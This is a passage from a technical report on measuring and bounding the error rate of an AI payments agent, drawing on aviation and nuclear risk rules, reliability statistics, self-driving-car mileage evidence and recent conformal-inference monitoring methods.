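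But when a cluster does occur, ten dangerous errors happen at once. Which pattern is worse depends on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Isolated errors | Clusters of ten | Worse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first error is decisive and later ones add nothing | 9.5% chance a year | 1.0% chance a year | Isolated |
| Harm adds up | 0.1 units a year | 0.1 units a year | Neither |
| Ten errors together do 100 times the harm of one | 0.1 units a year | 1 unit a year | Clusters |

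Whether isolated or clustered errors are worse depends on the harm that one error does on its own. If a single payment to a sanctioned party would lead the bank to close the company's accounts, isolated errors are worse because they give the company more separate chances of losing its accounts. Clusters are worse if wrong payments drain a limited cash reserve or happen faster than staff can recall them.

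This affects whether a company with ten offices should run the same model in all of them or a different one in each. Different models make it less likely that all ten offices run out of cash on the same day, but they also create more ways for a first illegal payment to happen. Diversity alone can't reduce both risks, so the company may want different models for making payments but the same thoroughly tested sanctions check in every office.

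Clustering also makes a clean record less reassuring. At this rate, a system has a 37% chance of going ten years without an error if errors are isolated, and a 90% chance if they come in clusters of ten. Ten years without an error is therefore weak evidence that a cluster can't happen.

Counting clusters instead of individual errors can change the apparent safety grade. A rate of 0.1 dangerous errors a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, slightly too high for SIL 1. If the errors come in clusters averaging ten, and the developer counts each cluster as one incident, the rate falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which meets SIL 1 and is close to SIL 2. Developers should therefore state whether they are counting errors or incidents, and give the size of the largest plausible incident.

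## How aviation and nuclear regulators limit risk inside an average

A system with a good average can still have periods of very high risk, either because errors cluster or because the whole system is temporarily in a worse state. Airliners and nuclear plants have such periods too. Their regulators use averages, but also have separate rules for times when risk is far above average.

### One in a billion

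In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the designs of airliners. How often it lets a failure occur depends on how much harm the failure would do, as the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
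| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

To calculate the average, an engineer defines a flight of typical length, works out the chance of the failure on each flight over a long period, averages those chances and divides by the flight's length in hours. The chance can differ between flights because an unnoticed fault may persist for many flights.

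The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the airplane's own systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that systems should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard together, so they assumed that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

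$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The target therefore rests on a rough estimate and an assumed count. An airplane with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have ten times the total risk that the British regulators intended. An AI developer who borrowed the figure without counting the ways the agent could cause a catastrophe could likewise exceed the intended total risk. The FAA has kept the number because airplanes designed with it, alongside other safety methods, have had an acceptable record. But a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

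The FAA also restricts what engineers may average over. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and causes a catastrophe on five flights in a billion. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. But the FAA tells engineers to divide the risk per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ and misses the target. A manufacturer therefore can't make a dangerous landing look safer by including hours of cruising in the average.

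### Specific risk

Suppose an airplane has a main system and a backup, and losing both would be catastrophic. The backup can fail without anyone noticing, and on one flight in 1,000 it has already failed before takeoff. On those flights, the main system has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of failing too. The average risk from this combination is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour},$$

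which meets the target. But passengers on the unlucky flights face 1,000 times the average risk, and nobody on board knows it.

The FAA (2006) called this specific risk, meaning the risk to an airplane under certain conditions, as opposed to average risk. The agency asked a working group of regulators and manufacturers to recommend a consistent way to handle specific risk. The group's 2010 report focused on airplanes that are one failure away from a catastrophe and flights whose risk exceeds the average limit. It also distinguished conditions that people can identify before takeoff, such as equipment they know is broken, from conditions that may exist without anyone knowing.

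Members of the group recorded seven dissenting opinions on hidden failures, and the group identified no measurable safety benefit from its proposals in the report. It argued mainly for consistency, because regulators had been applying limits anywhere from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ to the risk that remains after a hidden failure. The limits that eventually became law are therefore best read as workable conventions, and an AI regulator would have no reason to copy the exact numbers.

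### The 2024 rule

Until recently, FAA regulations didn't prevent it from certifying an airplane in which a hidden failure could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024, closed this gap for new designs. Section 25.1309(b) now sets these requirements, among others:

- **Single failures:** No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and every catastrophic condition must also be extremely improbable, which the FAA's guidance puts at about 10⁻⁹ per hour.
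- **Hidden failures:** The manufacturer must eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical and minimise how long any others can go unnoticed. This doesn't apply if the system would meet its safety targets even with the hidden failure present.
- **Pairs of failures:** Stricter conditions apply where two failures would cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical. Once any one hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per hour. For each failure that could complete a pair, the probabilities of the hidden failures it could combine with must add up to no more than 1/1000.

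The FAA had proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to all significant hidden failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would be burdensome where a catastrophe needed three or more failures. The FAA agreed and kept the limit in law only where two failures could cause one. For other hidden failures, its guidance accepts meeting the 1/1000 limit as one way to show that the manufacturer has minimised how long they go unnoticed.

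The FAA's guidance has numerical examples, which the table below adapts. Each row assumes that adding further protection is impractical.

| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Risk of catastrophe per hour once it is | Average risk per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| 4 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails, because the hidden failure is too likely |
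| 1 in 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails, because too much risk remains once it has happened |

The two designs that fail have lower average risks than the two that pass. In the third row, the hidden failure occurs four times per million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. Checking every 250 hours would lower its probability to 1/1000, and the design would pass. More frequent checks wouldn't help the design in the last row, so the manufacturer has to make the other components more reliable or add another layer of protection.

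These calculations multiply the rate of a hidden failure by the time between checks, which gives its probability just before a check, when it is highest. IEC 61508 uses the average probability instead, so the shut-off valve described earlier could meet SIL 2 with one test a year. It would need a test every 500 hours to meet the 1/1000 limit.

The ban on catastrophic single failures applies no matter how unlikely the failure is. The FAA makes an exception only when any experienced person would agree that the failure wouldn't happen, and a manufacturer can't justify that exception with a probability calculation. Several failures also count as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. By that standard, if a payments agent and a sanctions check shared a supplier database, their failures would count as a single failure.

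### Time at risk in nuclear plants

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies more on judgement. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a draft guide for the inspectors who assess safety cases. Principle RF.2, "Time at risk", covers periods of unusually high risk, such as when staff make a difficult repair or dismantle an old facility. ONR accepts that these periods are sometimes unavoidable, but asks the operator to assess and justify each one.

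Suppose that during a one-week repair, a worker's risk of dying in a radiation accident rises to a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. ONR's limit for tolerable risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. One week at the higher rate adds only about 1 in 52,000 to the worker's risk for the year, so the operator could do five such repairs a year and stay under the limit, provided the risk was negligible the rest of the time.

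Under RF.2, that calculation is not enough by itself. A justification should not rely solely on numerical estimates or on "averaging risk over a longer period", and the short duration should not be the only argument either. The operator should have suitable controls, a way to recover if the work goes wrong, and monitoring that shows whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. Inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending the period. The ONR draft also warns against changing how often an activity takes place just to lower the annual figure.

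The wording may still change. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), ONR's consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and the final version was due in December. It had not appeared by late November. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, already covers the idea in an appendix on time at risk.

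The draft also has separate levels for accidents that kill many people. For each kind of risk, the "basic safety level" marks where risk becomes unacceptable. Below the much lower "regulatory focus level", inspectors don't press for further improvements.

| Risk from radiation accidents | Basic safety level | Regulatory focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular person | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
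| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Neither level is a legal limit, and an operator below the basic safety level must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The first row concerns one person, however many others are exposed, while the second concerns all accidents at a site.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1-in-20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. That is half the basic safety level for an individual, and the expected number of deaths is 0.05 a year. If accidents kill people one at a time, the plant stays within both basic safety levels. If a single accident would kill all 1,000, that accident has a 1-in-20,000 chance each year, which is five times the basic safety level for 100 or more deaths. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, so only the second row of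 the table distinguishes them.

### An agent in a worse state

An AI agent can also have periods of specific risk. Suppose the company updates the payments agent's model once a month. The agent gets 2% of payments wrong on the first day, while staff find and fix the new version's problems, and 0.035% wrong on other days. That makes about 524 errors a year, just within the 0.1% target, but two thirds of them occur on the 12 update days, which have 29 errors each compared with one or none on an ordinary day. ACI permits this pattern because the agent builds up an error allowance between updates and uses it at the next one.

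The company knows when its updates happen, so it can treat each one as a period of heightened risk. It could keep using the old version to make payments for a day while the new one only proposes them, and be ready to switch back if the new version performs badly. Updating four times a year instead of 12 would cut the annual total to about 297 errors, if nothing else changed. But there would still be 29 wrong payments on every update day, and ONR's draft warns about this kind of improvement.

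Broken monitoring is harder to deal with, because it can go unnoticed. A week without error reports would raise the agent's setting from 0.001 to about 0.1, whether or not the agent had made any errors. The FAA tells manufacturers to treat the loss of a warning as a failure in its own right, normally a major one. For the agent, that would mean setting a limit on how often monitoring may fail, instead of assuming it always works.

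The FAA's method for hidden failures applies almost directly here. Suppose the error-reporting system breaks silently once every 20,000 hours on average. Checking it every 20 hours keeps the chance that it is broken at or below 1 in 1,000. An automatic test that sends a dummy error report every hour would lower that limit to 1 in 20,000. The company also needs a rule for how long the agent may keep working after a failed test, just as airlines may need time limits for flying with equipment they know is broken.

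Deferring to the clerk is only a partial answer, because the overloaded clerk described earlier would fail the test the FAA applies to flight crews. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors, so a manufacturer that relies on the crew must verify that they will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time.

### When nobody knows the failure rate

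The comparison with aviation doesn't hold when nobody knows how often the bad state occurs. Aviation engineers estimate a component's failure rate from the service history of similar components in similar conditions. They use the rate from the middle of the component's life, after early defects have shown up and before it wears out. An agent that gets a new model every month may never reach such a stable period, and the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one.

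Inspecting an agent is also less informative than inspecting a backup pump. A mechanic who tests the pump learns whether it works and can repair it if it doesn't. An operator who gives the agent 100 test invoices learns how it handles those invoices, but the agent may still fail on a layout that none of them uses. A fraudster may also strike when the agent is most vulnerable, whereas a main pump doesn't fail because someone has noticed that its backup is broken.

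The FAA uses probabilities only for hazards that engineers can control statistically. For design mistakes in complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, it recommends a disciplined development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases. A long-run error rate for an AI agent can't replace the evidence that such a process provides.

When a failure's probability is impractical to estimate, regulators can also assume that the failure has already happened, as the FAA does for jammed flight controls. The manufacturer must show that the airplane can still fly and land safely with the jam. Any further failures that would prevent this must have a combined probability of no more than 1/1000.

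A company could assess the payments agent in the same way. It would assume that someone has corrupted the supplier database and that the agent is fully confident in every wrong account number, then identify what else could stop the payments. For example, a separate program could block the first payment to any changed account number until an employee confirms the change with the supplier, using a phone number stored outside the database. The company can test this safeguard without knowing how often databases become corrupted, by changing account numbers in a test system and counting how many wrong payments get through.

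## Checking how much evidence supports the rate

Suppose the company changes 300 account numbers in its test system, and the safeguard blocks every resulting payment. This sets an upper limit on how often the safeguard fails, but doesn't prove that it never fails. A test like this can support a moderate failure-rate target, but it would have to run for thousands of years to support the lowest targets in aviation and industrial safety.

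### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A clean test therefore gives a 95% upper limit of

$$p \le \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 blocked payments, the safeguard's failure rate is at most about 1%. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean test would occur at most 5% of the time. It is not a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the assessor knew before the test.

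An agent that has no failures in a period could therefore still average three failures per period of that length. For example, the payments agent could complete a year without a serious error and still average three a year.

| Limit to support | Clean trials needed | If a trial is one payment, at 60 an hour | If a trial is one hour of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 50 hours | 125 days |
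| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 5.7 years | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 5,700 years | 342,000 years |

One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. If failures cluster, the test has to be even longer.

### Two arguments from 1993

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing couldn't establish the reliability that aircraft makers required of software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

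Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how much a program's reliability improves as programmers fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

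The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently, a majority fails on about three in a trillion. But testers also need evidence that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If the tester then assumed independence, they would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand.

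Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run without failure is likely to continue. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no knowledge of that rate. After a clean period t₀, the chance of surviving a further time t is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

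After one year without a serious error, the payments agent would have a 50% chance of going another year without one and a 9% chance of going another ten. An agent would need a record of a billion hours without a serious error to have a 50% chance of completing another billion.

Other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success on the next at 11 in 12. Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took almost 12 times as much total testing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence would raise the reliability that developers could demonstrate, but not by nearly enough. A developer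 who achieved extreme reliability wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

These arguments don't rule out testing for moderate targets. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed numerical limits, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

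Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for slow systems that are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. This exception could apply to AI agents. The SIL 1 limit for the payments agent is one dangerous error in six million payments. Supporting that limit takes 18 million payments without a dangerous error, or 34 years of normal work. If the agent needs ten seconds per invoice and the company runs 1,000 copies in parallel, the test takes about 50 hours.

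The company would then need 18 million realistic invoices with known correct answers. It could generate them by computer, but the generator might leave out the layouts that confuse the agent. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers could be trusted.

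### What prior knowledge can add

Strong prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but it's hard to express without adding unjustified assumptions. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify one in full, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior.

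Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini helped to develop, asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate can't realistically be. Many priors fit those two statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the claim. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most p, where p is above ε, is at least

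$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

In this worst case, a good system only just meets its goal, and a bad one is only just worse than p, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. Solving for the number of clean trials that gives confidence c yields approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

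Suppose the payments company wants 95% confidence in the SIL 1 limit and aimed for a dangerous error rate ten times lower:

| Confidence before the test that the agent meets the goal | Clean payments needed | Time at 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 million | 65 years |
| 50% | 20 million | 37 years |
| 90% | 5 million | 9.5 years |
| 95% | None | None |

The rule of three gives 18 million, so prior knowledge shortens the test only for someone who is already fairly sure. In the last row, the conclusion comes entirely from the prior. An assessor should therefore examine the evidence for θ as closely as the test results. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on safety subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional means. For the payments agent, those are the bank's payment limit and the sanctions check, since nobody can verify a language model that way. No test, however long, can support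 a limit stricter than the goal ε unless the assessor has further prior knowledge.

The records of failures also have to be detailed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. The assessor sets a floor only on the total failure rate. After one failure, enough further successes can restore the required confidence if the log omits the failure's type, so the vaguer log makes the same monitor look safer. If the log includes the type, the assessor's confidence drops to zero and never recovers, because a monitor good enough to meet the claim might almost never fail in that way. Setting a separate floor for each type lets confidence recover, but the assessor needs evidence for both floors. The operator of the payments agent should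 likewise record whether each error was a wrong account, a wrong amount or a duplicate.

### The mileage evidence from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known test of these ideas. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the classical method to calculate how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing a rate no higher than that takes 275 million miles without a fatality.

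Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference, for a manufacturer aiming to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident in advance that the cars meet that goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. If one fatality occurs, the assessor with 90% confidence needs about 1.6 billion miles, assuming the lowest possible rate is one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. The requirement rises this much because a conservative assessor has to allow that cars meeting the goal might be so safe that even one death would be strong evidence that the goal wasn't met.

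Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles when that analysis appeared in 2020. By June 2026, the miles Waymo lists for five metropolitan areas, all driven without a human driver, totaled 271 million, up from about 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026). At that rate, the fleet covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

This total doesn't settle the question about fatalities, although it is close to Kalra and Paddock's number. Their test requires that nobody died, and Waymo's headline figure combines serious injuries and deaths. Even at the human rate, we would expect only about three deaths over this distance.

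For more common harms, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. If crashes are independent and the human benchmark is accurate, the true reduction is unlikely to be below about 87%. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found a smaller advantage for crashes in general, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles.

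These results apply to the places and software that produced them. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, just enough for the 90% assessor, and the manufacturer then updates its software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 99% sure the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the original test, because the strong prior evidence is about the old version and the assessor can judge the new one only by comparison with it.

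Waymo could collect so much evidence only by putting its cars on public roads. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a way to limit the risk while evidence accumulates. The operator starts with a small deployment, conservatively estimates how likely the system is to run without failures for a limited time, and expands the deployment as safe operation supports a stronger prediction. The payments company could do the same by starting with one office.

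### Comparing ACI with a tested rate

If an agent makes no errors on 3,000 test invoices, a tester can be 95% confident that its chance of error on the next invoice is at most 0.1%, provided that invoice comes from the same mix as the test. The figure no longer applies if a fraudster chooses invoices to defeat the agent. ACI's bound on recorded errors would still hold, but it doesn't limit the chance of error on any single invoice.

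Tests can support lower rates than ACI, which can't adjust without errors, but the evidence goes out of date. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts of an AI system whenever its model, prompt, tools or workflow changes. If the company updates the model monthly, each version handles about 43,800 payments. A month without dangerous errors supports a limit of three a month, or 0.004 an hour, about 400 times the SIL 1 limit. Operating experience can't support a lower limit for a version unless the company keeps that version longer or can justify carrying over evidence from earlier ones.

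ACI also makes an operating record harder to use as test evidence. The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, but each clean payment raises the agent's threshold. After a month of clean payments, the agent acts on invoices that it would have passed to the clerk at the start. An operator who wants to use the record this way should hold the threshold fixed while collecting it and not let it rise afterwards.

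In a safety claim, the two methods can cover different parts of the system. ACI can limit how many errors reach the sanctions check, and a test can show how many of them the check stops. In the worst case described earlier, where all 526 errors are attempted illegal payments, the check must miss fewer than one attempt in 6,000. Showing this takes 18,000 test attempts without a miss, or half an hour of testing at ten payments a second. The test is of little use, though, if all 18,000 names are spelled exactly as they appear on the sanctions list.

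### Errors that nobody notices

Both methods depend on someone recognising errors. If d is the share of errors that anyone ever notices, then

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{measured error rate}}{d}.$$

If one error in five is never noticed, d is 0.8 and a measured error rate of 0.1% corresponds to a true rate of 0.125%. The payments agent then makes 657 wrong payments a year, of which 131 never appear in the log. If the clerk also handles a fifth of the invoices, the true rate among the payments the agent makes alone is 0.156%.

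A clean test has the same weakness. With d at 0.8, the upper limit is 3.75/n instead of 3/n, so supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 3,750 invoices instead of 3,000. That correction is small, but it assumes that every error is equally likely to be noticed. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid but may keep quiet if they are overpaid. If nobody ever notices overpayments, clean trials provide no evidence about them, however many there are. Salako and Muhammad's model leaves out uncertainty about which decisions were correct, so their results don't solve this problem either.

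The company can estimate d by planting errors. Suppose it puts 100 wrong payments into the records that the accounts department reconciles, and the staff find 80. Allowing for chance, d is between about 0.72 and 0.88, so a measured rate of 0.1% means a true rate between 0.11% and 0.14%. The planted errors should include overpayments and payments to plausible but wrong accounts, or the estimate of d will be too high.

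The company can also have an auditor recheck a random sample of payments that everyone believed were correct. The rule of three applies here too, so the auditor has to check 12,000 payments and find no errors to show that fewer than one payment in 4,000, the rate in this example, is a hidden error.

Errors discovered late distort the measured rate most in short trials. If every error takes two weeks to surface, a four-week trial has found only half of its errors when it ends, and a true rate of 0.1% looks like 0.05%. The company should wait another two weeks before it calculates the rate. Over a full year the distortion is small, because only about 20 of the 526 errors are still undiscovered at any time. Errors that never surface distort the rate by the same proportion however long the trial lasts. Late reports also lengthen the worst burst that ACI permits.

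## Choosing a stronger guarantee

A tested safeguard can stop particular errors, but the agent may also need a stronger guarantee than a long-run average. Researchers published several in 2026. Some hold at every moment or over a whole task, while others limit the harm from errors or cover particular kinds of action. Each needs more information than ACI or makes stronger assumptions about the data, and most leave more decisions to people.

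### Validity at every moment

An anytime-valid guarantee holds at all times simultaneously with a stated probability, so an operator can check the record at any time and stop. Khosravi and Huo's Conformal Selective Acting (CSA) provides one. Unlike ACI, CSA controls the share of errors among actions taken.

CSA starts by deferring every action while it tests candidate thresholds, 15 in the experiments. Each threshold has an imaginary betting account that starts at 1. Whenever the agent proposes an action that the threshold would allow, CSA bets a fraction λ of the account on the action being right. A right action multiplies the account by 1 + λα, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α).

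If the threshold's true error rate is α or higher, these bets make no money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the account ever reaching K is at most 1/K. This limit covers the account's whole history, so the guarantee holds at every moment. With 15 thresholds and a confidence setting of 5%, CSA approves a threshold once its account reaches 600. The agent then uses the most permissive approved threshold.

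Khosravi and Huo replayed eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, with targets from 5% to 30%. CSA never exceeded its target in 480 runs. At the targets they chose for their main comparison, it answered between 29% and 72% of the questions, often fewer than half, and deferred the rest. In another 160 runs, they arranged the questions in deliberately difficult orders. CSA again never exceeded its target, while ACI exceeded it at some point in 135 runs. But CSA answered no questions in 9 of the 16 arrangements, although the paper's abstract describes the method as "non-refusing" in every case.

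The theorem gives a weaker guarantee than these results suggest. It limits the error rate to α plus a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the number of actions. After a year of payments, the margin is still about 0.3 percentage points, ignoring constant factors, so the guaranteed limit for the payments agent is roughly 0.4% rather than 0.1%.

Low targets also make CSA very slow to start. Its standard rule places small bets, so at a target of 0.1% an account needs about 6 million checked payments without an error, or 12 years of work, to reach 600. The proof permits larger bets. The largest that CSA allows would cut the wait to about 13,000 error-free payments, or nine days, but a single error would then halve the account. A developer could also start the test before deployment, using old invoices with known answers.

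CSA's guarantee also holds only if the risk at an approved threshold doesn't rise. The basic version never withdraws its approval, even if someone corrupts the supplier database the next day. Another version restarts the test at fixed intervals, which Khosravi and Huo suggest setting at 1,000 to 2,000 decisions. The payments agent makes that many decisions in about a day, but they are far too few to pass the test again at a target of 0.1%. ACI's limit on the error count holds without this assumption, so a company that switches from ACI to CSA gains a guarantee that holds at every moment but loses protection against sudden change.

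CSA also requires knowing whether each deferred action would have been right. Kotte (2026) proves in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that this information is essential if the data can change in any way. An operator who learns outcomes only for the actions taken can't guarantee a limit at every moment unless the agent never acts. With full information, a monitor that Kotte tested stayed within its target in all 16 trials on data from a new source. On easier data, it still let through 65% to 97% of outputs. The payments company can get this information by comparing the clerk's answers with what the agent would have paid, provided the clerk is right.

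### Treating a whole task as one unit

Suppose an agent makes a payment by reading the invoice, identifying the supplier and sending the money. If each of these three steps goes wrong at most 0.1% of the time, up to 0.3% of payments could go wrong. The simplest way to keep the error rate for whole payments to 0.1% is to divide that 0.1% among the steps, allowing each one 0.033%. This works however the errors are related, because the chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

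*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested dividing an error limit between two steps in agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Each step produced a set of possible answers. With a total error limit of 10%, both sets contained the right answer in 92.7% of cases on average, across 12 combinations of model, data and settings. Dividing the limit is cautious when both steps fail on the same difficult cases. Auditing the two steps together tightened the bound by 13.7%, but using only a separate certificate for each step and a limit on how much their errors overlap tightened it by just 0.6%. Li tested only two steps and didn't measure how many cases the smaller limits for each step would send to people.

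The guarantee failed completely when Li ran a classifier on traffic from a different dataset. The classifier's prediction sets never contained the right answer, even where its single best guess was right 78% of the time. But 96% to 100% of the sets were empty, so an agent that acts only when exactly one option remains would have deferred nearly all of that traffic. An operator can watch for empty sets without knowing the right answers, and a sudden rise in their number is a good reason to stop the agent.

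A developer who controls every step can instead calibrate on complete tasks. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) treats each robot run as a single observation. Separate runs can be independent even though the moments within a run depend on one another. The paper's monitor predicts whether a run will fail, in time to stop the robot or call a person, and comes with limits on missed failures and false alarms.

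In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) use the same idea to keep a simulated vehicle away from obstacles when it has only noisy measurements of its position. They found the largest estimation error in each of 500 recorded runs, then chose a safety margin large enough to cover 95% of runs and, in effect, enlarged the obstacles by that margin. A filter changes any command that would take the vehicle out of the region where it can stay safe. The vehicle then has at least a 95% chance of avoiding every obstacle throughout a five-second run.

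This method doesn't send any decisions to a person, but its safe region is smaller, and the guarantee doesn't apply outside it. The method also requires a model of how the vehicle moves, recordings of the vehicle's true position, and new runs that resemble the recorded ones.

The payments agent has no equations of motion, but the company could treat each day as one run and count it as a failure if it has more than ten wrong payments. That would address bursts directly. To limit such days to 0.1%, the company would need at least 999 recorded days, or almost three years without a change that makes the old days unrepresentative. Even then, if days are independent, the chance of at least one such day in a year could be 31%.

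ACI can also be combined with calibration on whole runs. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) does this for robots that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. Its theorem gives an upper bound, which holds with a stated probability, on the share of steps in a new run where the prediction error exceeds its allowance. The bound is loose for short runs. With a target of 5%, a step size of 0.05 and 100 steps, one term alone adds 20 percentage points to the bound.

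Cao and Bansal's experiments are more useful for showing what kind of error report an adaptive method needs. In their simulation, a car drove onto a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. They tested a filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), which adjusts when the learned safety estimate disagrees with a second figure computed from the same learned system. Both figures can be wrong in the same way, and the car using this filter hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter compared the model's predictions with what the car's camera showed, and it steered the car away in time. The payments company should likewise take its error reports from suppliers and the bank, not from the agent's own checks.

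### Counting severe errors more heavily

ACI tightens the threshold by the same amount after a 5-euro mistake as after a 500-euro one. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace the 1 that ACI records for each error with

$$1 + \beta c,$$

where c is the cost of the error on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much cost matters. The average of these weighted errors approaches α. In the long run, the error rate is then at most α and the average cost per decision is at most α/β.

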